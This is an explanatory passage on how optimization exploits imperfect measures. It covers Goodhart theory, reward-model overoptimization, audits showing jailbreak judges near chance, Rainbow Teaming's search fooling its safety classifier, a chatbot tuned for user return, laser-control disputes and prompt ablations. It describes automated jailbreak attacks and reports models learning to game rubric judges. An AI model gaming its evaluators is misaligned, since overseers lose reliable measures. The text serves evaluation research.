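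In this example, the true gain would recover once the cutoff passed 100 points, because only a good prompt could then pass, even with a confused judge. A heavy-tailed error has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the true gain shrinks to zero as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper bound, the gain grows without limit.

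El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that heavy tails can also reverse the ranking among the top candidates, so that those with the worst goal values tend to have the highest yields. They let the goal range from 0 to 1 and give the error a power-law distribution, for which the average error above any large value x exceeds x by an amount proportional to x. With a decay power of 3.5, one of the values they plot, and a yield cutoff of 3, candidates with a goal value of 1 need an error of at least 2 to pass, and those that do have an average yield of about 4.3. The average rises to 5 for passing candidates with a goal value of 0, because they need an error of at least 3.

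Even so, an independent error can't make the surviving candidates worse on average than the full set, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of passing. The search can do harm only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst candidates get the largest errors, and the goal falls to its minimum as the yield rises. A judge whose scoring errors are largest on gibberish would behave this way.

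El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective a search can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the yield and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are too pessimistic as a general rule, because bell-curve errors impose no such limit, and in one of the paper's examples, where the goal also has a thick tail, selection becomes harmful only at around the top one in four million.

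Some evidence suggests that real errors are milder. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer, to score thousands of random and model-written texts. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case, and the best text from the search scored only 2.2, while ordinary text averaged 0.3. But a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably do depend on quality.

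### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a search keeps optimizing against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

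One method was best-of-n, which generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and the team fitted α and β to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The team chose this formula using searches with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is a smaller extrapolation than the values of n suggest, because d only grows from 2.4 to 3.2. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

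Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. Independent bell-curve errors can't explain why the score then fell, since they would have let it keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which the optimized answers no longer resemble the ones the reward model was trained on.

These experiments are now old, and they concern choosing outputs, not inputs. Best-of-n picks one answer to one question, while a prompt optimizer picks from instructions that another model wrote, and its choice has to work on every question. The fitted values of α and β therefore can't be used to decide when to stop a prompt search. The experiments also use a gold model in place of a person, so the curves leave out any mistakes the gold model makes.

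### Auditing the judges of attacks

Attack searches are hard on a judge because they produce strange outputs in enormous numbers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people on such outputs. The audit used 100 harmful requests from a standard collection called HarmBench, four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and five kinds of attack:

- sending the plain request repeatedly
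- PAIR
- GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search
- Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters in the request and tries up to 10,000 versions

People rated 6,642 of the outputs that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The scale ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and outputs rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The raters scored compliance rather than accuracy, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful.

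People judged 1,437 of these outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision on this collection was only 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, which should be 22% harmful and 78% harmless.)

The audit then gave four other judges a sample of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy varied with the attack and the model. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of outputs from plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from plain requests to the larger Gemma model. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem. With Llama's outputs, the probability that a judge called JailJudge would score a random harmful output above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

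Adding more judges didn't help much either, because they made the same mistakes. Three judges were right 51–59% of the time overall, but only 17–30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

The audit's main weakness is that people rated only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, which almost any judge would classify correctly, and the screening removed most of those easy cases. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to borderline outputs. The audit also can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. The screening doesn't affect the measurement of StrongREJECT's precision, since precision concerns only flagged outputs.

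### Correcting a success rate

Even a very accurate judge will produce false successes if an attack makes enough attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 attempts, the judge will flag about ten replies. Since one flagged reply counts as a successful attack, this safe model would almost certainly fail the test.

Now suppose the model really does fail in 0.025% of attempts. The judge would flag about 2.5 real failures and 10 false ones, for a precision of 20%. One flagged output is then weak evidence, but several are stronger. If the errors are independent, the probability that five flagged outputs include at least one real success is

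1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 67%

and 14 flagged outputs bring it above 95%. If all five confuse the judge for the same reason, the probability could be as low as 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first, as PAIR does.

The audit also multiplies attack success rates by the judge's precision to correct for false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it, because it had produced the most false alarms.

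Multiplying by precision underestimates the success rate when each request has several flagged outputs. If an attack gets 90 of 100 requests flagged and precision is 20%, the corrected rate is 18%. But if each of those 90 requests has five flagged outputs with independent errors, about 60 of them should have at least one real success. It is safest for people to read the flagged outputs, which is much less work than reading all 10,000 outputs.

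Precision also depends on how often the attack works. A judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% when half of the outputs are harmful, but 15% when only 1% are. Precision measured on a balanced test therefore doesn't apply to an attack that rarely succeeds.

*AutoRISE* (2026) describes another automated red-teaming system. Its first judges used StrongREJECT's scoring instructions and often counted a reply as harmful just for discussing a harmful topic. New instructions to judge whether the reply would actually help someone do harm raised precision from 66.5% to 91.3% on 1,100 examples with human labels. However, these examples came from existing collections and not from the system's own search, whose outputs might be harder to judge.

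*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracked attacks as they progressed. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat from early to late in optimization, and the judges' accuracy didn't improve. The paper suggests that these attacks stop a model from refusing but don't make what it then writes any more harmful. The comparison included early outputs only if StrongREJECT had flagged them, so most early refusals were missing. Optimization could therefore have produced many more harmful replies without making the average flagged reply worse.

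### How Rainbow Teaming's search misled its evaluator

The first version of Rainbow Teaming scored each prompt by the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target model's reply was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search found prompts strange enough to confuse both models. The classifier began marking safe replies as unsafe, and the grid filled with attacks that didn't work.

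The team replaced the score with the pairwise comparison that the published version uses. The judge compares each pair of replies several times with the order swapped, and the team uses the majority verdict.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested a search that used scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, against one that used comparisons. The score-based search did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which it had not used. It also stalled, because the score is a probability, and once a prompt scores close to the maximum of 1, no other prompt can beat it by much. The comparison-based search kept replacing prompts even after the grid was full of successful ones.

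The comparison judge, GPT-4, was also a different and much more general model, so the test doesn't separate the effect of comparing from the effect of changing judges. Either way, GPT-4 exposed the problem because the search hadn't optimized against it.

The team then compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on 100 replies from finished searches. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, and people agreed with one another 83% of the time. These figures are much better than those in the later audit, probably in part because the sample wasn't limited to replies that a judge had flagged. They are less impressive given that people rated about 70% of the replies unsafe, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with them about 70% of the time.

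### Detailed scoring rules and a second judge

The attacker that Padmakumar and colleagues trained against checklists shows fewer signs of exploiting its judge, although that judge was only a small model or the target itself. The attacker improved on unfamiliar goals when scored by Garak's detectors, which were not used in training. It should not have improved there if it had only learned to exploit its judge. This evidence is limited, because the goals changed along with the scoring and the improvement was much smaller.

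Detailed rules can close off particular shortcuts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the reward for a reply is

a × (c + d) / 200

where a is how well it matches the attacker's objective, c is how harmful it is and d is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A harmful and detailed reply about something else earns nothing, since a is zero. A simple average of the three would give it two thirds of the maximum, and the attacker could learn to chase easier objectives.

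Rules don't remove the problem, because a judge still has to apply them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one judge and had a panel of stronger judges apply the same rules. Models of several sizes learned to exploit the training judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar comparison to detect gaming during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers. If the training judge's average rises from 60 to 80 and the stronger judge's rises from 50 to 70, the gap stays at 10 points, and the training judge is merely lenient. If the stronger judge's average rises only to 52, the gap grows to 28 points, and most of the training judge's gain is probably false.

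The same check would be easy to add to a prompt search by having a second judge score the best prompt from each round. It would miss mistakes that both judges make, and the safety audit suggests these are common, so people should still read a sample.

### A chatbot optimized for next-day return

A judge can at least be compared with people, but a yield is harder to check when the target behavior takes months to appear. Zhu and colleagues, three of whom work at Slingshot AI, used their optimizer SAGE on Ash, the company's mental-health chatbot. The yield was the share of users who came back the next day.

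In each of eight cycles, SAGE analyzed recent conversations and proposed new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed them, and up to three then ran alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours, with users assigned at random. The company then adopted the new prompt with the largest increase in next-day return, provided it passed the safety checks. It adopted a new prompt in seven of the eight cycles.

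Multiplying the measured improvements gives a relative increase of 29.4%. This is too high because of the winner's curse, so the team pulled each result toward the average of all 19 candidates, which was 1.02%. The noisiest results moved the most. The first winner's measured gain of 5.91%, with a standard error of 5 points, shrank to 1.63%. The corrected total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation of the selection process gave a similar result, 11.1%.

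The new prompts therefore probably did bring more people back. Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why it is useful to measure whether people return. The app records it automatically, whereas many people don't finish questionnaires. Earlier research on Ash found that people who used it more also improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. And the company can't measure long-term benefit unless enough users stay.

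The first and third reasons explain why next-day return is convenient. Only the second connects it with benefit, and that connection may not be causal. People who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app, or motivated people may be more likely both to get better and to keep using it. In either case, a prompt that brings users back wouldn't necessarily help them get better. Some people might return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and others might stop because they feel well.

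Besides return, the company automatically measured how often each prompt led to unsafe messages or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a prompt that made either worse could not win. In the fourth cycle, a prompt that encouraged brevity had an acceptable result for next-day return, but the company rejected it because 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. A check for unsafe messages alone would have let it through, since its rate of those was slightly lower than the current prompt's. For the winning prompts, no more than 0.04% of messages were unsafe. The company also monitored the live tests and could withdraw a prompt automatically.

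These checks make some of the worst outcomes less likely, and one of the most successful changes told the chatbot to be honest rather than agreeable, which is hardly a manipulative way to keep people coming back. But the checks are designed to detect harmful messages, so they can't show that a conversation helped. A prompt could pass all of them without affecting anyone's depression. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that next-day return is a proxy and that symptom changes take too long to measure for each new prompt.

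The company could still test the finished prompt once, by randomly assigning users to it or the original and comparing their symptoms after a few months. Its policy forbids leaving users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse, so it kept no group on the original. But the main evidence that the original is worse is that fewer people came back the next day.

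## Finding out what the optimized input changed

A closed-loop search can find a pulse or prompt that works without revealing why it works. The reason matters to anyone who wants to use the input on a different molecule or task, because some of its features may help only in the original case and others may do nothing.

### More intensity or a better shape

In many laser reactions, a molecule must absorb several photons almost at once. In the simplest case, a reaction that needs n photons runs at a rate proportional to Iⁿ, where I is the light's intensity. Halving the length of a pulse without changing its energy doubles the intensity but halves the time available, so the total yield rises by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 32 for six photons. A search for the highest yield may therefore just find the shortest pulse. Even a complicated mask may only cancel distortions elsewhere in the laser.

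Gustav Gerber's group checked for the effect of intensity with the iron compound from their 1998 experiment. For every pulse, they recorded the reaction yield and how much light the pulse produced in a frequency-doubling crystal, which depends on the pulse's intensity and not on the molecule. Brif and colleagues report that the two signals rose together when the goal was to knock an electron off the molecule without breaking it, so the search was mostly finding more intense pulses. When the goal was to change the ratio between two fragments, the ratio did not correlate with the crystal signal, and pulses that produced the same amount of frequency-doubled light gave widely different ratios.

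This is good evidence that the ratio depended on more than average intensity, but a single number can't describe how the intensity varies during a pulse. Suppose one pulse has an intensity of 1 for one unit of time, and another has an intensity of 2 for 1/6 of a unit and 0.5 for 4/3 units. They have the same energy and produce the same amount of doubled light, which depends on the square of the intensity, I², added up over time. The yield of a six-photon reaction depends on I⁶ instead, and is almost 11 times as high with the second pulse. Two pulses can therefore produce the same doubled light in the crystal but different reaction yields, for reasons unrelated to quantum interference.

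### The dispute over broken molecules

Marcos Dantus's group at Michigan State University came to a very different conclusion about fragments after firing about 10,000 pulse shapes chosen in advance, rather than running a search. *Control of Molecular Fragmentation Using Shaped Femtosecond Pulses* (Lozovoy, Zhu and colleagues, 2008) reports the results for 16 molecules. These included acetone and acetophenone, which Robert Levis's group had used, but not Gerber's iron compound. Shaping changed the relative amounts of some fragments by a factor of ten. But pulses with very different shapes gave essentially the same fragments if they produced the same total number of ions.

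Lozovoy and colleagues attribute the change in fragments to the length of the pulse and reject peak intensity as the cause, although Brif and colleagues summarize their claim as intensity controlling the fragments. Making the focal spot ten times wider, which spreads the light over 100 times the area, did not change the ratio between two fragments of para-nitrotoluene, their main test molecule. Raising the pulse energy about sevenfold didn't change the pattern either. They propose that the molecule first loses an electron, and the resulting ion then keeps absorbing light and breaking into smaller pieces for as long as the pulse lasts.

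The group also ran a test much like Gerber's. Zhu's *Control of Chemical Reactions Using Shaped Femtosecond Pulses* (2011) describes 537 pulses, of which 128 produced the same total ion yield and the same amount of frequency-doubled light, to within measurement error. The highest fragment ratio among these 128 was almost twice the lowest, but the whole spread was consistent with an error of about 13% per reading. A researcher who ran a search and kept the pulse with the highest ratio could easily have mistaken this noise for control.

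Levis replied, according to Brif and colleagues, that the Dantus group had worked above the saturation intensity, where nearly every molecule at the center of the beam loses an electron. In his view, the interference effects that make a pulse selective occur at lower intensities, and such intense light hides them. Brif and colleagues add that no fixed set of pulses, however large, is certain to include the best one. Their review isn't neutral, since Rabitz co-wrote it and worked with Levis on the acetophenone experiment.

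Lozovoy and colleagues did run tests at and below saturation. Shaping the pulse had almost no effect at saturation, and well below it, noise hid any effect there might have been. They found no difference between two families of pulse shape at any of the three intensities. The comparison above saturation is convincing, but the one at low intensity is weak because noise could have hidden a real difference. Levis's objection therefore still limits how far the result applies.

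The objection about the fixed set of pulses is less persuasive. The group tested a tiny fraction of the 10^200 pulses their shaper could make, but a genetic algorithm also tests only a few thousand. It succeeds because some early pulses are slightly better than others. If partly selective pulses existed, a varied sample of 10,000 should have contained some, unless their advantage was smaller than the noise. Lozovoy and colleagues suggest that searches have controlled fragmentation so well because the problem is easy, since the shortest pulses usually break molecules least and the longest break them most.

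That possibility also weakens the common comparison with transform-limited pulses, which are the shortest possible. Brif and colleagues report that shaped pulses "dramatically outperform" them at breaking up rings of eight sulfur atoms, but any longer pulse might have done better if the goal was small fragments. Lozovoy and colleagues point out that simply stretching the pulse also gave smaller fragments in the same experiment. It would be fairer to compare the shaped pulse with a plain chirped pulse that produces the same amount of frequency-doubled light.

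The Dantus group also questioned the best-known result from Levis's experiments, the conversion of acetophenone into toluene. In *Comment on 'Closing the Loop on Bond Selective Chemistry'*, Zhu, Gunaratne and colleagues looked for toluene at intensities above and below saturation, with pulses from 35 femtoseconds to more than a picosecond long. They also moved the focus of the beam after Levis told them where it had been in his apparatus. They found no toluene. They used unshaped and chirped pulses and did not repeat the search, so another pulse shape might still make toluene, but the original result needs an independent replication.

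None of this is evidence against interference in general. Lozovoy and colleagues found an exception in their own work. One chirp nearly doubled the amount of a fragment that comes from doubly ionized para-nitrotoluene, though that fragment made up less than 1% of the ions. The evidence for interference is much stronger in simple atoms. Brif and colleagues describe searches that found "dark" pulses, which don't excite the atom at all because the different routes cancel, as theory predicts.

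### Three ways to simplify a pulse

A search has no reason to remove a feature that does no harm, so the best pulse often contains a lot of irrelevant detail. Control pulse cleaning discourages this detail by changing what the search maximizes to

J(u) − λ × c(u)

where c(u) measures how many features the pulse u has and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each. An invented example shows that the choice of λ matters:

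| Pulse | Features | Yield | Score with λ = 2 | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 90 | 74 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 88 | 82 | 58 |
| C | 1 | 70 | 68 | 60 |

A small penalty selects B, which does almost everything A does with fewer features, but a large one selects C, which may work differently. Ludger Wöste's group found both effects in experiments that Brif and colleagues describe. When the group ionized one isotope of the potassium molecule K₂, a weak penalty removed the unnecessary colors and left the ones that matched particular transitions. With a molecule of sodium and potassium, NaK, the route to ionization changed with the strength of the penalty. Cleaning can therefore reveal one way to reach a high yield, but the original pulse may have worked differently.

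The experimenter can also give the search fewer settings to adjust. For NaK, Wöste's group described the phases of all the colors with a short sum of waves, then reduced the number of terms until the pulse was simple enough to interpret. Pearson and colleagues got a similar benefit from the breeding rule that smooths the phases, because it removes random variation that the search would otherwise leave. Strasfeld, Shim and Zanni (2007), in *Controlling Vibrational Excitation with Shaped Mid-IR Pulses*, instead simplified each optimized pulse after the search, systematically cutting parts off it to learn how it excited vibrations in a tungsten compound. Cutting settings before the search is riskier, since too few can create traps.

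Principal control analysis uses the whole record of the search, including the failures. White, Pearson and Bucksbaum, in *Extracting quantum dynamics from genetic learning algorithms through principal control analysis*, applied it to liquid methanol, whose carbon–hydrogen bonds can stretch in step (the symmetric mode) or out of step (the antisymmetric mode). Two searches, one for each mode, had tried 2,720 pulses with about 25 phase settings each. The analysis has four steps:

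1. For each pulse, calculate the difference δᵢ between each phase and the next. (Shifting every phase by the same amount has no effect that matters here, so only differences count.)
2. For each pair of differences, calculate the covariance Cᵢⱼ = ⟨δᵢδⱼ⟩ − ⟨δᵢ⟩⟨δⱼ⟩, where the brackets mean an average over all the pulses. It is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this table of covariances. Each is a combination of settings that varied independently of the other combinations, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the search ranged along it.
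4. Keep the combinations that correlate most strongly with the yield, and discard the rest of the best pulse.

Three combinations stood out, two of which mattered for each mode. The simplified pulses kept 66% of the original pulses' squared length for the symmetric mode and 88% for the antisymmetric mode. Their intensity rose and fell about three trillion times a second, which matches the difference between the two vibrations' frequencies. This pattern was much harder to see in the original pulses.

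A correlation in a genetic search can also be accidental. If a pulse with one useful setting becomes the ancestor of most later pulses, its useless settings spread too and also correlate with a high yield. Firing the simplified pulses at methanol would have checked this directly, but White and colleagues don't report doing so.

The methanol experiments have a further problem. The experimenters measured the yield from peaks in the spectrum of the scattered light, and Brif and colleagues cite an argument that the heights of these peaks don't show how many molecules vibrate in each mode. On that view, the pulses changed the light through ordinary optical effects rather than steering the molecules. Identifying which features of a pulse raise the yield doesn't establish that the yield measures what the experimenter thinks it does.

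### Many pulses with the same yield

Even a clean, simple pulse may be only one of many solutions. A level set is the collection of all inputs with the same yield:

L(c) = {u : J(u) = c}

With 100 adjustable settings, requiring a particular yield is one equation, which generally leaves 99 directions in which the pulse can change.

For example, when an atom has to absorb two photons at once and has no energy level in between, only the sum of the photons' frequencies matters. If the shaper adds some phase to a color above the center of the spectrum and subtracts the same phase from the color equally far below, the pair's total phase doesn't change, so all the pairs still reinforce one another. The experimenter can choose a different shift for every pair, which makes the pulse longer and weaker without changing the yield. Brif and colleagues report that searches found pulses that excited atoms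 as well as transform-limited pulses did, despite much lower peak intensities.

In these pulses, all that matters is that opposite phases cancel. The individual bumps in the phases are arbitrary, but someone who saw only one pulse might try to explain each of them.

The top of the landscape also tends to be flat in many directions. Near the best pulse u*, a small change δ gives a yield of approximately

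J(u* + δ) ≈ J(u*) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the table of the landscape's curvatures. If Hδ = 0, the yield hardly changes, and the search has no reason to prefer one value to another. Brif and colleagues use this flatness to explain why optimized X-ray generation tolerates so much laser noise. It also means that many settings in the final pulse may be there by chance.

Repeating the search helps because features that appear in every good solution are more likely to matter. Testing an explanation's predictions is a stronger check. Cardoza, Baertschy and Weinacht (2005), in *Understanding learning control of molecular fragmentation*, worked out how a laser pulse controlled one molecule, used that explanation to predict how well control would work in similar molecules, and confirmed the predictions by experiment.

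### Which answers a prompt changed

Prompts have level sets too, since two prompts can have the same score and get different questions right. Mitra and Mahmud therefore compared answers question by question before and after optimization. If R answers change from wrong to right and G from right to wrong, then

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

GPT-5 wrote the prompts for two smaller models. These are some of the results on held-out questions:

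| Task | Model | Questions | Fixed (R) | Broken (G) | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a statement is legal hearsay | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| The same hearsay task | GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Removing private details from a request (PUPA) | GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
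| Six academic subjects (MMLU) | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |

On the hearsay task, a third of GPT-4o mini's answers switched between right and wrong, but its score barely changed. Some results can change even when the same prompt is rerun. In Mitra and Mahmud's rerun of an unchanged prompt with GPT-4o mini on IFBench, one of 42 results changed, compared with ten after optimization. The new prompt therefore probably caused most of those ten changes, although the two runs had different starting prompts. Mitra and Mahmud report no such rerun for the hearsay task.

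A sensible explanation of why an optimized prompt works can be misleading. In a hearsay task for GPT-4.1 mini, the original prompt was one sentence asking the model to decide whether the statement was hearsay. GPT-5 replaced it with a six-step legal procedure, and the score on the selection set rose from 76% to 96%. On new questions, the procedure corrected seven wrong answers but made six correct answers wrong. That net gain of one is little evidence that the procedure taught the model some law, though a reader would naturally explain the higher selection score that way.

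Other gains transferred better. In the 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on new questions, about 66% as much. The gain shrank slightly for the academic subjects (from 2.9 points to 2.6) and more for the other tasks (from 15.0 to 8.9). The optimizer had also received the selection questions as feedback, so the drop may come from prompts fitted to those questions as well as from the winner's curse.

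### Which edits go with a gain

Question-by-question records show how the answers changed, but not which part of the prompt was responsible. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analyzed 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy between revisions that included it and revisions that didn't.

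Optimizers don't choose edits at random, so the comparison needs an adjustment. Suppose an edit appears in 80% of revisions to long prompts but only 20% of revisions to short ones, and there are equal numbers of each. A simple average would mostly compare long prompts with short ones. Gong and Wen give each revision that contains the edit a weight of

w = p / e(X)

where p is the overall share of revisions with the edit and e(X) is the share expected for a prompt with characteristics X, such as its length and previous accuracy. Here, edited long prompts get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and edited short ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so both kinds count equally. Revisions without the edit get weights on the same principle.

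Four associations remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons:

| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Asking for short or simple answers | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Adding redundant or irrelevant information | Step-by-step sequences | −6.0 points |
| Asking the model to monitor its own reasoning | Step-by-step sequences | +6.2 points |

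The result for logic is plausible, because a model told to be brief may skip the reasoning it needs. The mathematics result is less reliable, because most of it comes from one set of simple arithmetic problems, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on the other set. The starting prompts also averaged 97% on mathematics, so edits could raise that average by at most 3 points but could lower it much further.

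Gong and Wen repeated the analysis with simple text measurements, partly to check scores that GPT-4o had assigned to the prompts. They treat the word-count result as support for their finding about redundant information, but the two effects have opposite signs. On the sequence tasks, revisions that lengthened the prompt did 9.7 points better than those that didn't. Both results could be true because length and redundancy differ, but the word-count result doesn't confirm the redundancy finding.

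The larger limitation is that optimizers change several things at once. Reminders and requests for step-by-step reasoning appeared together in 24% of the pairs. An optimizer may also add reminders because a prompt is already doing badly for reasons the adjustment doesn't capture. So Gong and Wen describe their results as associations rather than causes. The results are useful for deciding which edits to test first.

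### Control experiments for prompts

Answer format can mislead a prompt search in much the same way that intensity misleads a laser search. In Mitra and Mahmud's tests on competition mathematics, the scoring program reads only a number after a special marker and ignores the reasoning before it. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 such problems but forgets the marker on 12 of those. An optimizer then adds a page of mathematical advice and a sentence about the marker:

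| Prompt | Problems solved, according to a person | Problems solved, according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 68 |
| Optimized | 80 | 80 |

The score rises by 12 points, but the model is no better at mathematics. Some of the mathematics gains that Giummarra and colleagues measured had a similar cause. One sentence is enough to describe the correct format, and the page of advice would not help on a task with a different marker.

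Like Gerber's group, developers can record a second signal for every prompt, in this case the share of answers the program can read. They can also record answer length, because almost any edit that makes a model reason for longer may raise its score. A fair reference is the original prompt with only the formatting sentence added, just as a plain chirped pulse is the fair reference for a shaped one. A small penalty for each extra sentence would work like control pulse cleaning.

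The most direct test is to remove the edits one at a time and score each shortened prompt on new questions. The full prompt should be scored twice to show how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. With five edits and 220 questions, this takes 5 × 220 + 2 × 220 = 1,540 runs.

Removing edits one at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. If two sentences both ask for the marker, deleting either one changes nothing, so both look useless even though deleting both would lower the score by 12 points. Adding each edit separately to the original prompt would show that either sentence is enough, but it would miss edits that work only in combination. Testing every combination of five edits covers both cases and requires 32 prompts, or 7,040 runs at 220 questions per prompt.

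An explanation should also predict which answers will change. If a prompt works because of a rule about rounding, removing the rule should mostly break answers to problems that involve rounding. If it breaks just as many answers to other problems, the rule probably helps for some other reason.
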